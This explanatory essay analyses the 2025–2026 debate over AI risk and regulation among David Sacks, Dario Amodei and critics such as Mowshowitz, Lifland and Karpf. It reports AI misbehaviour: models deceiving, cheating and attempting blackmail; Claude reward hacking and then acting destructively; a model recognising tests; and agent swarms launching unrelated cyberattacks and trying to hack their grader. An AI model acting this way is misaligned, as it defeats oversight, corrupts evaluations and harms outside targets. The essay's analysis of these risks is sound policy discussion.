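On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and crypto, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that the current situation was "Goldilocks". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints his post in full.

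According to Sacks, the pessimists had predicted that the leading AI model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the best models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were starting to specialise. He thought hard competition among five American companies would keep any company, alone or allied with the state, from gaining total control. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took his main message to be that fear of a single dominant model now looked far-fetched.

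Despite the fairy-tale name, Sacks based his argument on comparing a prediction with events, which is much better than assuming that the truth must lie between two extremes. But he concluded too much from the comparison. Evidence against a single winner is not evidence against every catastrophe, because five companies can all lose control of what they build, and competition may leave each of them less time to make it safe.

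The comparison also came early. *AI 2027* placed the take-off in 2027, so closely matched models in 2025 were no great surprise. Suppose someone gave a take-off with a single winner a 20% chance, and thought that matched models in August 2025 were 80% likely if it was coming and 95% likely if it wasn't. Seeing matched models should have lowered their estimate only to about 17%.

Sacks acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". By September 2026 Amodei had written that AI progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that this was starting to happen across the industry. If so, Sacks could have been right that no company would pull far ahead and still have been too relaxed about how fast AI would advance.

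In the Marginal Revolution post, Tyler Cowen agreed with Sacks and added that GPT-5, a new OpenAI model he liked, did not support the "more extreme (whether destructive or utopian) scenarios". Pairing the opposites is fair here because both scenarios need extremely fast progress, so a model that is merely good is weak evidence against both.

Fortune (2025) put Sacks close to Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, who had taken a middle position between Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. That comparison put Amodei at one end of the range of views, but five months later he described a different range and placed himself near its centre.

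### Amodei's "two opposite positions"

Amodei published his essay on AI's risks on 26 January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) thought the essay worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appears in about 2027. The country stands for AI running in a data centre. Amodei considers "two opposite positions" on whether the country would try to take over the world.

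The first position is that AI can't develop dangerous impulses, because developers train it to do what people ask. On this view, worrying about AI makes no more sense than worrying that a robot vacuum cleaner will kill someone. Amodei believes that Yann LeCun holds this position. Amodei answers that AI systems have already deceived people, cheated and attempted blackmail, and that training them is more like growing something than building it.

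The second view is that AI is bound to end up seeking power at humanity's expense. Its proponents argue that developers train AI on a huge variety of tasks, and that because gaining power helps with most of them, the AI learns to seek power in general. Amodei replies that they mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. He thinks they assume an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models are psychologically more complex and pick up many humanlike personalities from human writing.

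He then adopts what he calls a "more moderate and more robust version" of the pessimistic position, which has three steps:

1. AI models develop strange and unwanted behaviours, for many different reasons.
2. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some of them will be destructive.
3. A very capable AI that people can't reliably control could therefore threaten humanity, even if nobody can say exactly how.

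A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, for example, or conclude that people deserve extermination for the way they treat animals. It might also decide that the world is a video game and that winning means defeating all the other players.

Amodei argues for this middle position, giving a separate reason for rejecting each extreme and evidence for his alternative. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments that allowed cheating, which the company had used for real training. Claude cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person", and went on to behave destructively in other ways.

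Amodei's argument establishes only that the risk of disaster is real. The two positions he rejects amount to a 0% chance and a 100% chance, so rejecting both leaves every number in between. He goes further when he denies that disaster is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". His reply to the pessimists shows that they don't have a proof, but someone without a proof can still be right that the chance is, for example, 60%.

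His optimism has some support elsewhere in the essay, where he describes progress in shaping Claude's character and in looking inside models to see what they are computing. But he also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise when it was being tested. A model that knows this may behave better than usual, so good test results are harder to trust. Amodei's claim that humanity's odds are good is a judgment, and rejecting two extremes gives it almost no further support.

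His policy again rests on separate reasons. He calls "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI "fundamentally untenable", because if one company didn't build it, others soon would, and authoritarian countries would keep going if the democracies stopped. He thinks only a "slight moderation" is possible, in which democracies deny those countries advanced chips and use the resulting lead to be more careful. At home he wants laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, with stronger rules if stronger evidence of danger emerges.

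The value of this plan to wait and learn depends on learning in time to act. By his own estimates, there may not be time, because he thought powerful AI could be only one or two years away, and in June he wrote that Congress can take several years to pass a law.

### Did he describe the pessimists fairly?

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz says Amodei's essay slightly improved his view of Anthropic, but he accuses Amodei of "asymmetric bothsidesism". He means that Amodei poses as neutral between two sides while treating the more worried side worse, even though Mowshowitz thinks that side has a much better case.

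Amodei tells readers to "avoid doomerism", which he defines as including any "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He adds in a footnote that prophecies of salvation are also unhelpful, and he calls it absurd to shrug off the danger. But he names LeCun as an example of the optimists and nobody as an example of the pessimists, so readers can't look up what the pessimists said. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Harlan Stewart, who works for MIRI, complains that this gives Amodei plausible deniability.

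The more serious complaint is that Amodei rejects a view the pessimists don't hold. Shapira discusses an "inevitability" strawman with Stewart in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. As Bensinger and colleagues state it, MIRI's forecast of extinction is extremely pessimistic but conditional on something like current methods, so it leaves open the possibility that better methods would work.

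Yudkowsky also denies that the argument needs an AI with a single goal. He says writers use the example of an AI that wants only paperclips because it makes the reasoning easier to follow, and that an AI with a hundred different goals would have just as much use for power and resources. He is right about this, and the word "monomaniacally" in Amodei's essay is unfair.

Amodei's better point, which still holds after the correction, is that an AI may not choose its actions by working out what would best achieve its goals. Most people would like more money but never consider robbing a bank, because their character rules it out. Mowshowitz expects AIs to lose their quirks of character as they become more capable, and to act more or less optimally. The disagreement comes down to how well Amodei's evidence from today's models applies to the more capable ones Mowshowitz describes, which nobody has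 built.

Stewart also accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic said that people should act as though they might be in a pessimistic scenario unless they had sufficient evidence that they weren't. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action would require stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the second concerns rules that governments impose on everyone. Amodei says that a credible risk is enough reason for Anthropic itself to make significant sacrifices. But he says competition will make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on safety, which limits how much a voluntary effort can do.

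The best defence of the essay is that it suits its intended readers. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei was writing for people who know the basics but haven't thought much about the subject, and that they will find a lot of good material in the essay. These readers can reject Yudkowsky's whole argument and still accept Amodei's, because it assumes much less. Amodei also didn't use his middle position to reassure anyone, since he wrote that a competent official would probably describe his imaginary country as the most serious threat to national security in a century.

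But this robustness comes from making a weaker claim. "AI might turn on us" follows from "AI will turn on us", so every pessimist already believes the moderate version. Mowshowitz calls it an "extremely modest and obvious claim". It isn't halfway between the two positions in any useful sense, and people who agree on it can still disagree about whether the chance is 2% or 90%.

### The middle moves

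Amodei's proposals changed a good deal during 2026.

| Date | What Amodei proposed |
|---|---|
| January | Disclosure laws, chip export controls and a "slight moderation" in development |
| June | Compulsory testing by third parties, and government power to block dangerous models |
| September | Slower progress, evaluators working inside AI companies, and coordination among democracies and with authoritarian governments |
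| November | A law covering risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the pace of development |

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends disclosure as the right policy for earlier years, when nobody knew what form the risks would take and a detailed law might have missed the important ones. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047 for that reason. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says revealed very real risks to cybersecurity. He now wants the government to treat advanced AI somewhat as it treats aircraft, with compulsory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

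Sacks called this a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that Anthropic had "sought a middle way" between building AI recklessly fast and not building it, which would forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He then announced that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models.

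Amodei gave two reasons. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

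Amodei had said in January that stronger evidence would justify stronger rules, and people should change their minds when the evidence changes. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks his moderation was only a pose, but it doesn't fully explain why his position changed. His main objection to slowing down in January was that nobody could make rivals stop. Both of his reasons in September were about danger, and greater danger makes a slowdown more desirable but no easier to enforce.

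The two are connected if fear makes governments more willing to cooperate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But he considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and says that pacing doesn't mean halting.

He also maintains that the pause some people proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a strong reason to doubt that a pause would have helped research much. But extra time can also be used to write laws and negotiate with China, and in June he complained that policy was at least a year behind the technology.

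Between January and September, the sensible middle went from ruling out a substantial slowdown in AI to requiring a slowdown. Readers who trusted whichever position sounded moderate would have held both views within a year, even if they knew nothing about the cyberattacks or the faster progress that persuaded Amodei.

### Extreme or central?

Whether Amodei is a moderate depends on whom he is compared with. In 2025, Fortune placed him at one extreme of the debate. The UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* describes his January essay as an attempt at a "middle path" between doomsday prophets and reckless accelerationists. Sacks treats him as a champion of bureaucracy, and the AI Futures Project thinks he asks for far too little.

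Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, sets out that group's view. He supports much of the November plan, including compulsory testing and embedded evaluators, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development while governments try to negotiate an international deal. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would want the work to resume only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

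Lifland also estimates how much time Amodei's measures would gain. One measure is a waiting period during which companies may not use a new model to build better ones. Amodei suggests a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days to start with, and Anthropic is trying 14 days voluntarily. The company has also delayed training its next model by six weeks.

| Measure | Median delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Median delay before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
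|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

By the same modelling, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research carries on. These figures are very uncertain. They also assume that the waiting periods stay in force throughout the period of rapid progress, and the figures for the longer waiting period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

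Suppose we rank policies by how long they would delay AI that can fully automate AI research. If the debate runs from no delay to Amodei's 60–90-day waiting period, counted as two months, his proposal is the extreme one and the midpoint is one month. If the debate runs from no delay to ten years, the midpoint is five years, and the same proposal is less than 2% of the way along.

The answer should depend on how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that anyone is only a year or two from knowing how to make a superintelligence safe. A ten-year slowdown would waste most of a decade of medical progress if Amodei is right, while a two-month delay would achieve little if Lifland is. Neither can prove his estimate, but unlike a comparison with Sacks, evidence from research could make one of the estimates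 more plausible.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm. He objects to Anthropic's "race to the top", the idea that a careful company at the front of the field will lead its rivals to adopt better practices. As Amodei concedes, such a company also makes everyone else hurry. Mowshowitz thinks even the best current practices are still woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies the added haste.

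Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, doesn't fit on this line. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects less to the speed Amodei wants than to a company setting it. He believes Amodei is sincere, but he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he argues that each of the September proposals would benefit the company.

Karpf's best example is the plan to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf notes that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires it. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in the company. Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the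 accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at Enron.

Amodei's November essay answers part of this, since he asks for a law that would bind every leading company and for government power to block dangerous models. Some of the rules he has supported also bind Anthropic while exempting its smaller competitors, so he is unlikely to have supported them to gain an advantage over those competitors. But a company that helps write the rules can still leave out the ones it would find most burdensome. A midpoint between Sacks and Lifland would not solve that problem, because Karpf is asking who should decide.

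### Who caused the backlash?

Amodei writes that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top". They used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He believes this made a backlash against AI safety inevitable, and that by 2025 policymakers were basing their decisions on AI's opportunities instead of its risks.

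Mowshowitz calls this account false. He blames "a coordinated effort by power and economic interests", helped by people's tendency to relax when a predicted disaster hasn't happened yet. He accepts that worried people made mistakes, including the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and some proposed laws that would have covered models that were too small. But he says every important cause has sometimes overreached, and that most of the people involved were remarkably restrained.

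Sacks makes the opposite claim about money. According to Fortune (2025), he claimed that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", funded by billionaires in the effective altruism movement, had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Amodei thinks the public is worried because it recognizes that the risks are real. His disagreement with Mowshowitz is about why politicians stopped listening to those fears.

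The most detailed evidence comes from Tyler Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), in the newsletter Model Republic. Johnston collected over 10,000 tweets and identified dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine surged after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts that drew 173 million views.

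Johnston found that much of the campaign came from an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry (including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz) and political groups working for the industry. He also found active critics with no known industry ties, and a few on the left who regard fears about AI as industry hype. He acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI.

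This is good evidence that people with a financial interest amplified the backlash of September 2026, but weaker evidence that they caused it. Johnston searched for accounts pushing these arguments, so his sample can't show how common the arguments were among everyone else. Many accounts posting at once may be following a plan or reacting to the same news. His study also covers a different period from the one Amodei described, and the industry could have been more organised in 2026 than in 2023.

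The events fit both theories. The attacks followed a dramatic warning, as Amodei would predict, and many came from interested parties, as Mowshowitz would predict. The warning also won support. Johnston cites polling which suggests that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year, and he reports that many lawmakers called for regulation. Even if dramatic warnings provoke a backlash, they may win more support than they lose.

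Other evidence could separate the two explanations better.

| Evidence | If alarming warnings were the main cause | If economic and political interests were |
|---|---|---|
| When companies and investors began to fund opposition | After the most alarming warnings | When laws began to threaten their profits |
| Bills that cost companies the same, one promoted soberly and one dramatically | Much more opposition to the dramatic one | About equal opposition |
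| Countries with loud warnings but hardly any AI industry | A backlash there too | Little backlash |
| Politicians who turned against AI safety | They had heard the alarming warnings | They had heard from lobbyists or donors |

The evidence from SB 1047 slightly favours Mowshowitz. Supporters promoted the bill as common sense, and KQED reports that nervous politicians worried about Big Tech, not about the supporters' tone. But one bill in the industry's home state can't settle the question, and some of those politicians may have found the bill easier to resist because they already associated AI safety with wild predictions.

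Researchers could help test the first explanation by giving people the same facts and policy proposal in either sober or apocalyptic language, then measuring support for the proposal weeks later. The radical-flank experiments came close, but they measured support for groups rather than policies.

If Amodei is right, people worried about AI can reduce opposition by sounding more measured. But if Mowshowitz is right, companies will oppose costly rules however politely anyone proposes them, and a warning that is too measured may go unnoticed.
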